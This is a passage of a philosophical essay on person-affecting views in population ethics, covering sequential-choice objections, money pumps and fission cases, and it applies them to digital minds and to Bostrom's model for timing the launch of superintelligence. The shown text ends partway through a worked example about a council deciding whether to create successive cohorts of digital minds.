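An authority that keeps the valley empty acts against actualism's recommendation, so Ada's loss does not result from following the view. Gustafsson constructed cases in which an agent follows the recommendation at every choice node and an actual person still loses. Several recent arguments, including his, test person-affecting views by spreading a decision over several steps. These arguments rest on different assumptions about how far ahead the agent looks.

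### A loss to the only person who counts

In Gustafsson's Case One, an agent first goes up or down. If she goes up, only Alice will exist. If she goes down, Bob will exist too, and the agent will have to choose again.

| Choices | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | does not exist |
| Down, then up | 2 | 5 |
| Down, then down | 4 | 1 |

At the first node the agent can predict, but not control, what she will do at the second. She therefore uses backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them as given when making earlier ones. At the second node Bob is certain to exist, so both people count, and going up is better by 7 to 5. Going down at the first node would therefore leave Alice with 2. The agent in fact goes up at the first node, so Alice is the only actual person, and actualism says the agent ought to go up because Alice gets 3 rather than 2. If the agent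 had gone down twice, Alice would have had 4.

Gustafsson objects that following the view makes things worse for the only person whose interests count under it. He states the objection as a principle he calls Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto. If one outcome is better than another for everyone whose interests matter, and the agent could reach the better outcome through some series of choices, then a theory should not require every step of a series that leads to the worse one. Actualists cannot answer that Bob would have counted if the agent had gone down twice. She does not go down, so Bob never exists and actualism gives his interests no weight.

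The argument depends on the sequence. If all three outcomes were available in a single choice, an agent who picked 3 for Alice would act wrongly, because actualism would require her to pick 4. That would be normative variance, but actualism would not recommend the loss.

It is enough for the argument that the view is impartial among the people it counts, even if it does not add up their well-being. At the second node, an impartial view treats 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob as just as good as 5 for Alice and 2 for Bob, which is better for both of them than 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. The case also avoids a common worry about backward induction, that it assumes an agent who has already chosen irrationally will choose rationally later. That assumption is unnecessary here because the choice that backward induction recommends at each node ends the sequence.

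Gustafsson's target is actualism, but the same numbers are a problem for presentism and necessitarianism if the agent re-evaluates who counts at each choice. If Alice is alive at the start and Bob is born before the second choice, both readings count only Alice at the first choice and both people at the second, so an agent who looks ahead goes up and Alice gets 3. Broome's parents would be in a similar position if they foresaw that they would share equally with a second child and therefore stopped at one. Actualism faces the problem only because the agent has to reason about a choice she will not reach, where Bob would be actual.

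A presentist or necessitarian can prevent the loss by fixing the class at the first node. The agent then goes down twice and Alice gets 4, but Bob gets 1 when he could have had 5, just as Cleo went without a flood wall. An actualist can do the same by counting only Alice even at the node the agent never reaches, but this is the Super-Strong Actualism that Gustafsson rejects. On the total view, the agent should go down and then up, for a sum of 7. This leaves Alice with only 2, but it does not violate the principle, because Bob's interests matter too.

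An actualist's best reply is probably that 4 was never really available, because at the first node the agent could bring about only 3 or 2 for Alice, and chose 3. This would be convincing if the obstacle were weakness of will or somebody else's decision. But in Case One the agent would go up at the second node because actualism requires it, so the view itself makes the better outcome unavailable.

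### When the same person exists either way

Someone might find Alice's loss tolerable because the plan that gives her 4 also creates Bob with a much worse life than he could have had. Case Two removes Bob from the better outcome.

| Choices | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | does not exist |
| Down, then up | 1 | 7 |
| Down, then down | 3 | does not exist |

Gustafsson stipulates that the agent would go up if she reached the second node. Bob would then be actual, and going up would give a total well-being of 8 rather than 3. At the first node, the agent will also go up, so only Alice is actual, and going up gives her 2 rather than 1. Alice therefore lives alone at level 2 when she could have lived alone at level 3. This violates what Gustafsson calls Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto, which compares outcomes containing exactly the same people. He considers this violation more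 worrying than the one in Case One. Averaging well-being instead of adding it leads to the same choices, because going up is still better by 4 to 3 at the second node and by 2 to 1 at the first.

Case Two is a problem for fewer views. At the second node Bob is not yet alive and will exist on only one of the two options, so presentists, necessitarians and comparativists all leave him out. They go down at both nodes, and Alice gets 3. The argument against actualism depends on what the agent is stipulated to do at the second node. If she would go down there, Bob would not be actual, and going down would be right because Alice would get 3 rather than 1. The agent would then go down at the first node as well. So actualism is compatible with Alice getting 3, but it gives the agent no reason to be disposed to go down at the second node, and it implies that every step is right whichever disposition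 she has.

### Agents who judge whole plans

An agent who uses backward induction predicts her later choices and treats them as facts. Under possibilism, the rival approach, she ought to follow the best plan now open to her, whether or not she would later abandon it. Gustafsson thinks backward induction suits actualists, who restrict morality to actual people, better than possibilism does, since backward induction and actualism both concern what will happen rather than what could. But an actualist might adopt possibilism to avoid his objection.

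Possibilism does not prevent the violation in Case One. Only Alice is actual at the first node, and the best plan for her is to go down twice, so the agent ought to go down. At the second node Bob would be actual too, and the agent ought to go up. If the agent does what she ought to at each node, Alice gets 2, which is worse for Alice than the 3 she gets if the agent goes up at the start. In Case Two, possibilism prevents the violation. The agent again ought to go down first, but the recommended steps no longer lead to Alice living alone at level 2.

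Gustafsson designed Case Three to restore the problem for agents who judge whole plans. It has three nodes and includes some lives that are not worth living. Going up at the start leaves Alice alone at level 1. The best plan for Alice is to go down twice, which gives her 2 but creates Bob at −8. Since the agent will in fact go up, only Alice counts, and the agent ought to go down. At the later nodes Bob would be actual, and his misery would count against continuing with the plan. According to the theory, the agent ought then to take a path that leaves Alice alone at −1, which is 2 units worse for her than if the agent had gone up at the start.

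A possibilist can point out that the agent in Case Three goes up and so disobeys the theory at the first node. Gustafsson answers that the agent would disobey it at some node whatever she did. For example, if she took the recommended path to the end, Bob would never exist, so only Alice would count throughout. In that case, the agent ought to have gone down at the second node, where Alice could have had 2.

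### The money pump

Comparativism ranks the outcomes in Case One in a circle. Alice alone at 3 is better than Alice at 2 and Bob at 5, which is better than Alice at 4 and Bob at 1, which is better than Alice alone at 3. Philosophers often criticise circular preferences by describing a money pump, in which an agent with such preferences willingly makes a series of trades and ends up with what she started with but less money (Gustafsson 2022).

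In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Shah (2022) applied the argument to Narveson's slogan. The example has three worlds that differ only with respect to Alice. In World 1 she will never exist, in World 2 she will exist and be slightly happy, and in World 3 she will exist and be very happy.

| Trade | Payment | Why someone guided by the slogan accepts |
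|---|---|---|
| World 1 for World 2 | She receives $0.01 | Creating a happy person is neutral, so the cent decides |
| World 2 for World 3 | She pays $1.00 | Alice will exist either way, and she will be much happier |
| World 3 for World 1 | She receives $0.01 | Whether a happy person exists is neutral, so the cent decides |

The trader is back in World 1 and has lost 98 cents. Giving possible people less weight does not prevent such losses. Suppose that a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units and that the trader discounts it by a factor of ten when Alice's existence depends on the choice. She moves to World 2 for nothing and pays 1 unit to reach World 3. She then accepts half a unit to return to World 1, because she values Alice's existence at only a fifth of a unit.

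Thornley replied in the comments that four families of person-affecting views each block the pump. Presentists refuse the second trade because Alice does not exist yet. Necessitarians also refuse it, because she never exists under some of the options. Actualists may refuse the third trade, since Alice will then be actual and her welfare will count. Harm-minimisers refuse the first, because Alice would be worse off in World 2 than she could have been. Shah largely accepted this, saying that his argument was about ordinary people's intuitions and does not reach many views in the philosophical literature. Among the readings in this debate, his argument most directly affects comparativism when it is applied to one pair of options at a time, without a further rule for larger sets.

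The pump assumes that the trader follows what Shah calls a local decision rule, judging each offer without considering later ones. Replies often assume that she knows all the offers in advance. A necessitarian who does not expect the third trade will think Alice is now certain to exist, and will pay the dollar. When she is then offered a way back to World 1, Alice's existence depends on the choice again, and she accepts the cent. Harm-minimisers can lose money in the same way if they do not foresee World 3 when they accept the first trade. Actualists are less vulnerable, because if the trader is going to complete the circle, Alice will never exist, and paying a dollar to make her happier benefits no actual person. An actualist could complete the circle only by mispredicting her own choices.

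MichaelStJules, a commenter on the post, considered what happens if the second trade is offered after Alice is born. Presentists and necessitarians who have made the first trade will then pay the dollar for her sake. They can refuse the third trade, which would now mean killing her or somehow making it so that she had never lived. But if they foresee all this before she exists, they should refuse the first trade, since it would leave them 99 cents poorer without benefiting anyone who counts at that stage.

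Another commenter, Ben Millwood, found this unreasonable. Someone deciding about the second trade might have to phone the hospital to ask whether a woman in labour had given birth yet. People would also have to frustrate their own later choices. MichaelStJules answered that only presentists have to make the phone call, and he defended the refusal to create Alice. Suppose a man would like to have a child if he could be a mediocre parent, but would rather be childless than do the hard work of being a good one. He knows that if he had a child, he ought to do that work. He can reasonably remain childless, and no child exists who is worse off for it. This is a good defence of looking ahead, but it does not explain why a birth should change the value of the same benefit to the same person.

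Harm-minimisers can refuse the first trade before anyone is born, and this refusal has some independent appeal. Lukas Gloor, also in the comments, imagined a selfish millionaire who accepts $1,000 to create a child who will grow up reasonably happy but poor. That seems bad if the millionaire could have given a child a much better start, though it would be fine for poor parents to have a child and do their best for her. But the same concern about avoidable shortfalls can forbid having children at all. In Thornley's example, a couple can have no children, Amy at 99 and Bobby at 100, or Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. However the couple divide their attention, one twin loses 1 unit, so if only harms count, the couple must remain childless.

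One could also try to stop the pump by treating the move from World 3 to World 1 as a loss equal to Alice's whole well-being, while still treating the move from World 1 to World 2 as neutral. Shah objects that this makes the advice depend on which outcome is the default. Preventing human extinction would be enormously important if described as avoiding a move from many happy people to none, but worthless if described as a move from none to many.

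### A benefit given and withdrawn

A defender can say that no one is likely to trade Alice's existence for cents. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, presents a similar sequence in which nobody loses money. A first button creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and also gives a 70-year-old stranger one extra year of life. A second button, available only afterwards, cancels the stranger's extra year and lets the new person live to 90. Adelstein thinks one should press the first button, because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and then the second, because the new person is now certain to exist and would gain twenty years while the stranger would lose only one.

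Together the buttons do nothing except create a happy person who lives to 90. Adelstein adds that if each of two presses is worth making, so is a single press with the same combined effect. So there is a reason to create a happy person for her own sake, which person-affecting views deny.

In the comments under Shah's post, Thornley reported an argument by Tomi Francis that has the same structure but compares outcomes instead of actions. The following numbers illustrate it.

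| Outcome | A hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 each | do not exist |
| Q | 41 each | 1 each |
| R | 40 each | 40 each |

Q seems better than P, because the existing people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems better than Q, because a hundred people lose one unit each and ten billion gain 39 each. If R is therefore better than P, then adding happy people is good, since R is P with ten billion happy people added. A presentist denies that R is better than Q, because the extra people do not exist yet. A necessitarian also denies this when all three outcomes are available. A comparativist accepts both steps but must deny that R is therefore better than P.

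Adelstein thinks backward induction is perhaps the most promising reply to the buttons case. An agent who foresees the second press knows that the stranger will not get the extra year, so she has no reason to make the first press. Adelstein objects that the chance to do something else worthwhile should count in favour of an action, not against it. He imagines one button that gives an existing person 10 units and creates a happy person but leads to the second choice, and another that gives only 8 units but does not lead to that choice. Backward induction implies that the agent should press the inferior button just to stop herself from later doing what she would then think right.

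Not all of this is a problem for a person-affecting theorist. The second press is worthwhile only for the sake of someone whose existence is still undecided at the time of the first, so before the first press it is not a further good that the agent would be giving up. The example with 8 and 10 units is harder to accept, because it gives the agent a reason to restrict her own later choices, like Broome's parents with their trust fund.

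Another reply to both the buttons and the money pump is that the outcomes with and without the happy person are unranked, as on Broome's critical-band theory. A cent or an extra year for a stranger then need not make either outcome better than the other. The trader no longer has to accept the first and third trades, although nothing yet forbids her from accepting them and losing 98 cents. Adelstein answers that some benefit to existing people must be large enough to justify creating a happy person. If the first button gives an existing person 70 more years, it is surely worth pressing. A second button could then cancel those years and give the new person an extra 300. The unranked view could withstand this objection only if no life could be good enough to justify taking back so large a benefit.

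*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) raises another difficulty for the view that such outcomes are unranked. Suppose one gamble creates exactly one of two people, with an even chance for each. A second gamble creates both or neither, also with even chances, and the lives in it are slightly better. Each person has the same chance of living in either gamble and a better life in the second, so the second seems better. But every result of one gamble differs in population from every result of the other. If such differences make outcomes incomparable, and a slight improvement cannot change that, then no result of the second gamble is better than any result of the first. The paper treats this as a reason to reject the incomparability, on the principle that one gamble cannot be better than another unless some result of it is better than some result of the other.

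### Two levers

These arguments concern whether to add people, while Thornley's Two-Shot Non-Identity case tests views about which people to create. In a single choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1 and Bobby at welfare level 100, wide views require creating Bobby. In the two-shot case, the agent first decides whether to create Amy and then, once that decision is final, whether to create Bobby. Because wide views are person-affecting, they permit either option in each of these decisions taken alone. But an agent who creates Amy and then declines to create Bobby produces the outcome that wide views prohibit in the single choice.

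Suppose first that a wide view permits this. Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation. On the permissive view, the agent may pull the left lever and then the right. But if the levers are lashed together, so that she must pull both or neither, she faces the single choice again and must not pull them. The effects on Amy and Bobby are the same, so it is hard to see why lashing the levers together should matter. The permissive view also gives up much of what made wide views attractive. If Clare could have the unhealthy child now and another child later, it would allow her to have the unhealthy child and then not have the other.

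The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that the rope matters because it removes the options of creating both children and creating neither. With those options available, creating only Amy may be permissible. Thornley replies by imagining four buttons, which create Amy, Bobby, both or neither. On Risberg's suggestion, the agent may press the button for Amy alone, even though the button for Bobby alone is also available. Few people who hold wide views because of cases like Clare's would accept that.

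Suppose that a wide view forbids creating Amy and then declining to create Bobby. Whether someone may have a child, or decline to, will then depend on her past choices. A friend who asks whether to have a child would have to say which children she has had and which she has declined to have. If she once had a child with a worse life than the new child would have, she must have the new one. If she once declined to have a child who would have been better off than the new one, she must not have the new one, however wonderful his life would be.

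A more moderate version applies the prohibition only if the agent, when she created Amy, foresaw the second choice or already intended not to create Bobby. This excuses a parent who learns of an unexpected opportunity years later. But Thornley finds the advice to the friend just as strange if the friend knew all along which choices she would face, and he doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. He also offers a proof that no wide view can avoid the problem. If lashing the levers makes no moral difference, then it is wrong to pull the right lever after pulling the left. If past choices make no moral difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever at all. The agent would then always have to create Bobby, which contradicts the claim that creating happy people is optional.

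The best reply for a wide view is to accept that past choices matter. Resolute choice, a popular theory, says that an agent should settle on a permissible plan and keep to it, even where a later step would have been optional without the plan. A woman who created Amy as part of a plan to have both children would then have to create Bobby. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in general in his book on money pumps, but Thornley says that he himself does not need to reject it everywhere. Thornley asks for whose sake the woman must now create Bobby. It cannot be for Amy's, because her life is already settled. If it is for Bobby's, the same reason would apply had Amy never existed. The remaining answer, that it is for nobody's sake, is awkward for a person-affecting theorist.

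Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism do not face this problem, because none of them forbids creating Amy instead of Bobby in the single choice. Thornley tests such narrow views by adding a third option, creating both children at level 10. Presentists and necessitarians count neither child, so they permit all three options. They therefore allow the agent to create Amy at 1 when she could have had 10 alongside another child with a decent life, and to create Bobby at 10 rather than 100 in order to add Amy.

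For an actualist, creating Bobby alone is now the only choice that is right if the agent makes it. Harm minimisation also requires it, since creating Amy alone harms her by 9 units and creating both harms Bobby by 90. But both views allowed the agent to create Amy alone before creating both became an option, and creating both is wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. A harm-minimiser can say that the new option gives Amy a complaint she did not have before. But the agent must then avoid that complaint by not creating Amy at all, even though her life at level 1 would have been worth living.

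## "Existing people" in the debate about digital minds, 2003 to 2026

Gustafsson's and Thornley's cases involve creating one or two people at a time, but writers on advanced AI discuss decisions that could create billions of digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that matter morally. These writers often speak of "existing people" but rarely say which reading they mean, and their arguments do not all depend on the same one.

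### A utilitarian who favours speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that, if computers could simulate human minds, about 10^38 lives would go unlived for each century that humanity delays settling the nearby universe. He argued that a total utilitarian should still put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

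Bostrom then asked what follows for utilitarians "of a 'person-affecting' stripe", whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now and people who "will come to exist". Taken literally, this view is actualism, and how bad extinction would be then depends on whether it happens. If humanity survives, the simulated people will come to exist, and extinction would have deprived them of their lives. But he said that on this view extinction would be bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.

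He explains in a footnote why he leaves future people out. The date of a person's life does not matter in itself, so effects on past and future people could count in principle. In practice, the facts behind the non-identity problem mean that our acts make hardly any future people better or worse off, except those who are already fetuses or fertilised eggs. This reasoning requires necessitarianism or comparativism, although it covers nearly the same people as presentism.

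For these people, extinction would mean losing about 40 years each. That would be a huge disaster, but Bostrom thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. The stakes rise if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies, perhaps for billions of subjective years. They would first have to avoid dying of old age, which gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason to want new technology quickly. The utilitarian must weigh this against the risk of catastrophe.

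### Copies, replacements and faster minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom consider how humans could share resources with digital minds. Anyone with spare hardware could copy such a mind, so the digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An owner could delete a mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition in its place. Economic pressure could make this common, and huge numbers of mentally mature minds would then die young even though they could have lived for a long time.

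As with Singer's hens, an equally happy replacement makes up for the loss on the total view but not on the prior existence view. Person-affecting views therefore give more protection to minds that are already running, but only if the replacement is a different mind and not an improved version of the same one.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and they measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective time. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 digital minds and doubles its computing power for a year. It could create 1,000 more minds or run the existing ones at twice the speed. If the computing power a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, either choice adds 1,000 subjective years, and the two are equally good on the total view if those years are equally good. A presentist or a necessitarian prefers the speed-up, because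 all the benefit goes to minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom therefore single out speed as especially relevant to person-affecting views.

Shulman and Bostrom's paper is mainly about "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. They argue that if we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create such beings, and we have a duty not to create them if this would harm existing people. They add that the second duty would presumably not apply if the harm fell on a later generation of humans, since the decision would also change which humans were born. A presentist does not need this exception, because her view already excludes later generations. The exception makes sense only if future people could count when their existence does not depend on the choice.

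Once the super-beneficiaries exist, these complications "drop away", because the new minds are then existing people on all the readings. Even under a view that had favoured keeping everything for humans, they must then count in full. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources, and the table applies their estimates before and after the new minds exist.

| Division of resources | Before, counting only humans | After, counting everyone |
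|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Best | Far from best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | Worst | Best |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or better | About 99.99% as good as the best |

The compromise works because digital minds could make the world so rich that humans could flourish on a tiny share of it. But a view that updates who counts as existing would still imply taking the last 0.01% from humans once the new minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for institutions that could protect the human share permanently, and suggest creating minds that would support the arrangement. Like Dasgupta, they ask whether it would be permissible to carry out such a commitment later. Their test is whether we would accept a similar rule for humans. For example, if people could duplicate themselves, a country might require them to share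 their vote with their duplicates.

### The 2026 model

In 2003, Bostrom described a balance between dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates that balance for AI far more capable than humans. He contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which considers existing people, with an impersonal one, which also considers generations whose existence depends on our choices. Neither description mentions people like Omar, who do not exist yet but will exist whatever we choose. His calculations exclude such people because they measure the life expectancy of "those alive today", which is a presentist reading with the class of people fixed at the present moment.

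In the simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to one third.

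A second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Life expectancy if the launch takes place after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which it falls. The first term covers the years people live before the launch. The second covers the years afterwards, allowing for the chance that a person dies while waiting or that the launch goes wrong. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date is about nine years away. By then a fifth of the people now alive have died, and the risk is down to 19%.

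The formula models only someone alive today, so it leaves out people born during those nine years. Necessitarianism would also leave them out, because if one option is an immediate launch that might kill everyone, nobody yet unborn is certain to exist whichever option is chosen. An actualist would include them if the delay will in fact occur.

Leaving out people who join the population later need not change the date, because a newcomer with an average of 40 years left would want the same launch date as everyone else. But a newborn has about 73 years ahead of her. If her yearly risk of death were a constant 1/73, the best date for her would be between 14 and 15 years from today. In a footnote, Bostrom describes how such differences could delay a launch indefinitely. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may plan to launch in a few decades, but a new cohort with its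 own reasons for delay may then replace them. The verdict would reverse because different people were deciding. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it happening under a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over timing.

Bostrom's calculation also leaves out digital minds. He groups them with theology and infinite ethics as "arcane" considerations, which he thinks are important but sets aside. The omission doesn't matter to a strict presentist, who gives no weight to minds that only the launch would create. But after the launch those minds would exist, and their claims might compete with those of the humans whose 1,400-year lives justified it. The 2020 compromise suggests that both groups could do well, but only if whoever then holds power keeps to it.

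### Objections and replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores what most people want. Bostrom discusses concern for others, noting that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only concern for people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations.

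A presentist could accept this objection without changing who counts, by including existing people's wish for humanity to continue. One online commenter on the paper tested how much this would matter by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The table applies this assumption to the example above, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

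| Whose interests set the date | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People with 40 years left who consider only their own life expectancy | 9.4 | 19% |
| The same people, if they give up a tenth of it for future generations | 19.6 | 6% |

A modest concern for posterity therefore doubles the wait and cuts the risk by about two thirds.

Other readers rejected the presentist starting point, objecting that an earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble with the existence of everyone now alive. In the discussion, Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible theory, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories hold seats in proportion to their credibility. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens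 than to treating all possible people neutrally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This is a good reply, because governments' behaviour fits a moderate view, which can still make the far future very important.

Another objection concerns adding up life-years. Bostrom notes that the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simplest model would then favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept this, but the fault lies in how the model combines people's interests, and a view that counted everyone who will ever live could share it.

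Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Only people alive at the time could vote, so newborns and digital minds would have no say of their own, though voters could still protect them.

A more sympathetic reader proposed counting people who will soon exist as well as those alive today. This adds a time limit that none of the four readings contains. If the proposal covers people who will soon exist whatever we do, it moves presentism towards necessitarianism and protects Omar. If it covers everyone who will in fact soon exist, it is actualism with a time limit, and it also covers any digital minds that a launch is about to create, of which there could be very many.

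### Forecasts of how fast the class could change

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

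The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create them. The median probabilities by date were as follows.

| By the year | Median probability that digital minds exist |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates suggested that, within five years of its creation, digital minds' collective welfare capacity could match that of a billion humans. Fewer than a billion digital minds could reach that total if they had greater capacities than humans, but total capacity is a more useful measure than population for a view that adds up interests.

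If these forecasts are right, a presentist could give digital minds no weight in one year and as much weight as a billion people five years later. The low figure for 2025 also means that she can't be sure who exists now. The group a necessitarian counts could grow even faster, since it expands as soon as a decision makes new minds inevitable.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median probability for 2040 also varied by group. It was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. However, Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and members of the American public also had a median date of 2050 for an even chance. The growth forecast is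 more speculative, because it depends on how a technology that may not exist yet would spread.

### When a digital mind starts and stops existing

Caviola and Saad considered giving participants a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but found no suitable rule and judged that most answers would not depend on it. Omitting the rule is reasonable for forecasts of total welfare, but a theory that gives priority to existing individuals needs one.

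Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running it and adjusting its numerical parameters. They store the result as a file, from which they can run many copies at once. A digital mind of this kind might begin to exist during training or when someone first runs the finished file, or a new one might begin with each run. Most of the surveyed experts expected only a small share of digital minds' welfare to occur before release, but some thought intense suffering in training might be a dominant part of these minds' good and bad experiences. If the mind exists during training, a presentist must consider its interests when choosing how to continue training. If it begins to exist only when the finished file is first run, she can ignore its interests until then, even while deciding what its life will be like.

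A necessitarian does not need to know exactly when a digital mind begins to exist. If the firm will run the file whatever else it decides, the mind counts beforehand, as Omar does. But she must know whether different training would give the same mind a different character or produce a different mind. For humans, the egg and sperm provide a rough answer to the equivalent question, but a training run has no obvious counterpart to them.

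Pausing a digital mind also raises the question of whether it still exists. Suppose a firm saves the state of a mind, Iris, and stops running her. It can restart her for 20 good years or use the hardware to run a new mind, Jules, for 30. The total view favours Jules. A necessitarian favours Iris, because she has already lived and so exists at some time whichever option the firm chooses. A presentist must decide whether Iris exists while she is paused. If she does not, the firm could cancel her claims by pausing her just before deciding. It is more plausible that she still exists, like a patient under anaesthetic.

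But then it is unclear when a mind stops existing. If the firm deletes the running program and keeps a backup, Iris is in much the same position as when she was paused, and a presentist who counts paused minds seems committed to still counting her. If the firm also destroys the backup, she has no future to protect. Necessitarians still count her, as they do dead humans.

Copying is harder still because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. Thornley explores the human equivalent, in which surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her psychology and continue her stream of consciousness. In the options with a split, Anna's figure covers only her life before the split.

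| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both extra people with no weight, a strict view rejects Split A, by 80 to 70. Yet Anna would clearly gain if only Lefty survived, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn that gain into a loss. So the view would reject an option that seems better for Anna and good for everyone else.

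Weighting each branch by half gives the right result in Split A, by 170 to 80, but it favors no split over Split C, by 80 to 70. Thornley argues that rejecting Split C is also a mistake. Split B is better for Anna than no split, because it would be better even with Lefty alone. Split C is better for her than Split B, because the total is higher and the two branches are equal. So Split C is better for her than no split.

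Counting only one of them seems arbitrary when the two halves of the brain are alike. With software, there may be a reason to count only one. If a program keeps running while a second machine starts from a saved copy, the program that kept running is arguably the original. But if the program stops and two machines restart it from the same saved state, the case is as symmetrical as Anna's.

The remaining answer is to count both in full. A person-affecting view that adds up well-being then faces what Thornley calls Repugnant Fission. If one mind could either have a wonderful life at well-being level 100 or split at once into 1,000 branches at level 1, the view requires the split, because the branches' total well-being is 1,000 rather than 100. The view can also require large sacrifices for the far future. Thornley imagines humans who reproduce by splitting, and calculates that the present generation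 would have to accept lives barely worth living for roughly an eight-in-ten-million chance of a long and wonderful future. Person-affecting views were attractive partly because they avoided such demands.

A defender could blame adding up well-being, or the assumption that we must always do what is best. But a defender of the total view could drop that assumption too, and so avoid the original demands without excluding anyone. The problem matters more for digital minds than for humans, because copying would be an ordinary way to create them. If copies count in full, a presentist who accepts even one digital mind as an existing person must give full weight to every copy anyone could make of it.

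## Successive cohorts of digital minds: a worked case

If copying digital minds takes few resources, a society could decide to create more of them many times within one human lifetime. Each decision would add a cohort, a group of minds created together. The following case uses invented numbers for two cohorts to show under which readings a society's plan would remain the right one as the population grows.

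Suppose a council controls all the hardware on which digital minds could run. It can create one cohort now and another later. The minds could work mainly for those who already exist, or the council could share resources with the minds. The table gives the total lifetime well-being of each group.

| Outcome | What the council does | Humans | First cohort | Second cohort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
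| S | Creates no minds | 10 | does not exist | does not exist | 10 |
| A | Creates the first cohort and favours humans | 12 | 1 | does not exist | 13 |
| B | Creates the first cohort, shares with it and stops | 8 | 7 | does not exist | 15 |
| C | Shares with the first cohort, creates the second and favours the incumbents | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| D | Creates both cohorts and shares with everyone | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

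The council makes up to four choices. It first decides whether to create the first cohort. If it does, it must either favour humans, which ends the sequence at A, or share. If it shares, it can stop at B or create the second cohort. If it creates the second cohort, it must choose between C and D.

The council knows all these figures from the start. No more humans will be born, everyone within a group fares equally well, and each cohort consists of the same individuals in every outcome that contains it. A cohort exists from the day the council creates it, which sets aside the question of when a digital mind begins to exist.

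Shulman and Bostrom give a practical reason why sharing might cost humans more with each cohort. If digital minds had as strong a claim to a basic income as humans, an equal payment would have to shrink as the number of digital minds grew, eventually to less than a human needs to live on. Rationing the money so that everyone benefited equally would not help humans much, because the same sum might buy a digital mind a year of life but a human only a day.

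### Working out who counts at each choice

Suppose the council is presentist or necessitarian and, at each node, reassesses who counts. Like a possibilist, it follows the best plan then open to it. Gustafsson notes that decision theorists call this approach naive choice. The two readings agree at every node.

| Choice | Who counts | Scores of the outcomes still open | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the first cohort? | Humans | A 12, S 10, C 9, B 8, D 6 | A |
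| Favour humans or share? | Humans and the first cohort | C 17, B 15, A 13, D 11 | C |
| Stop or create the second cohort? | Humans and the first cohort | C 17, B 15, D 11 | C |
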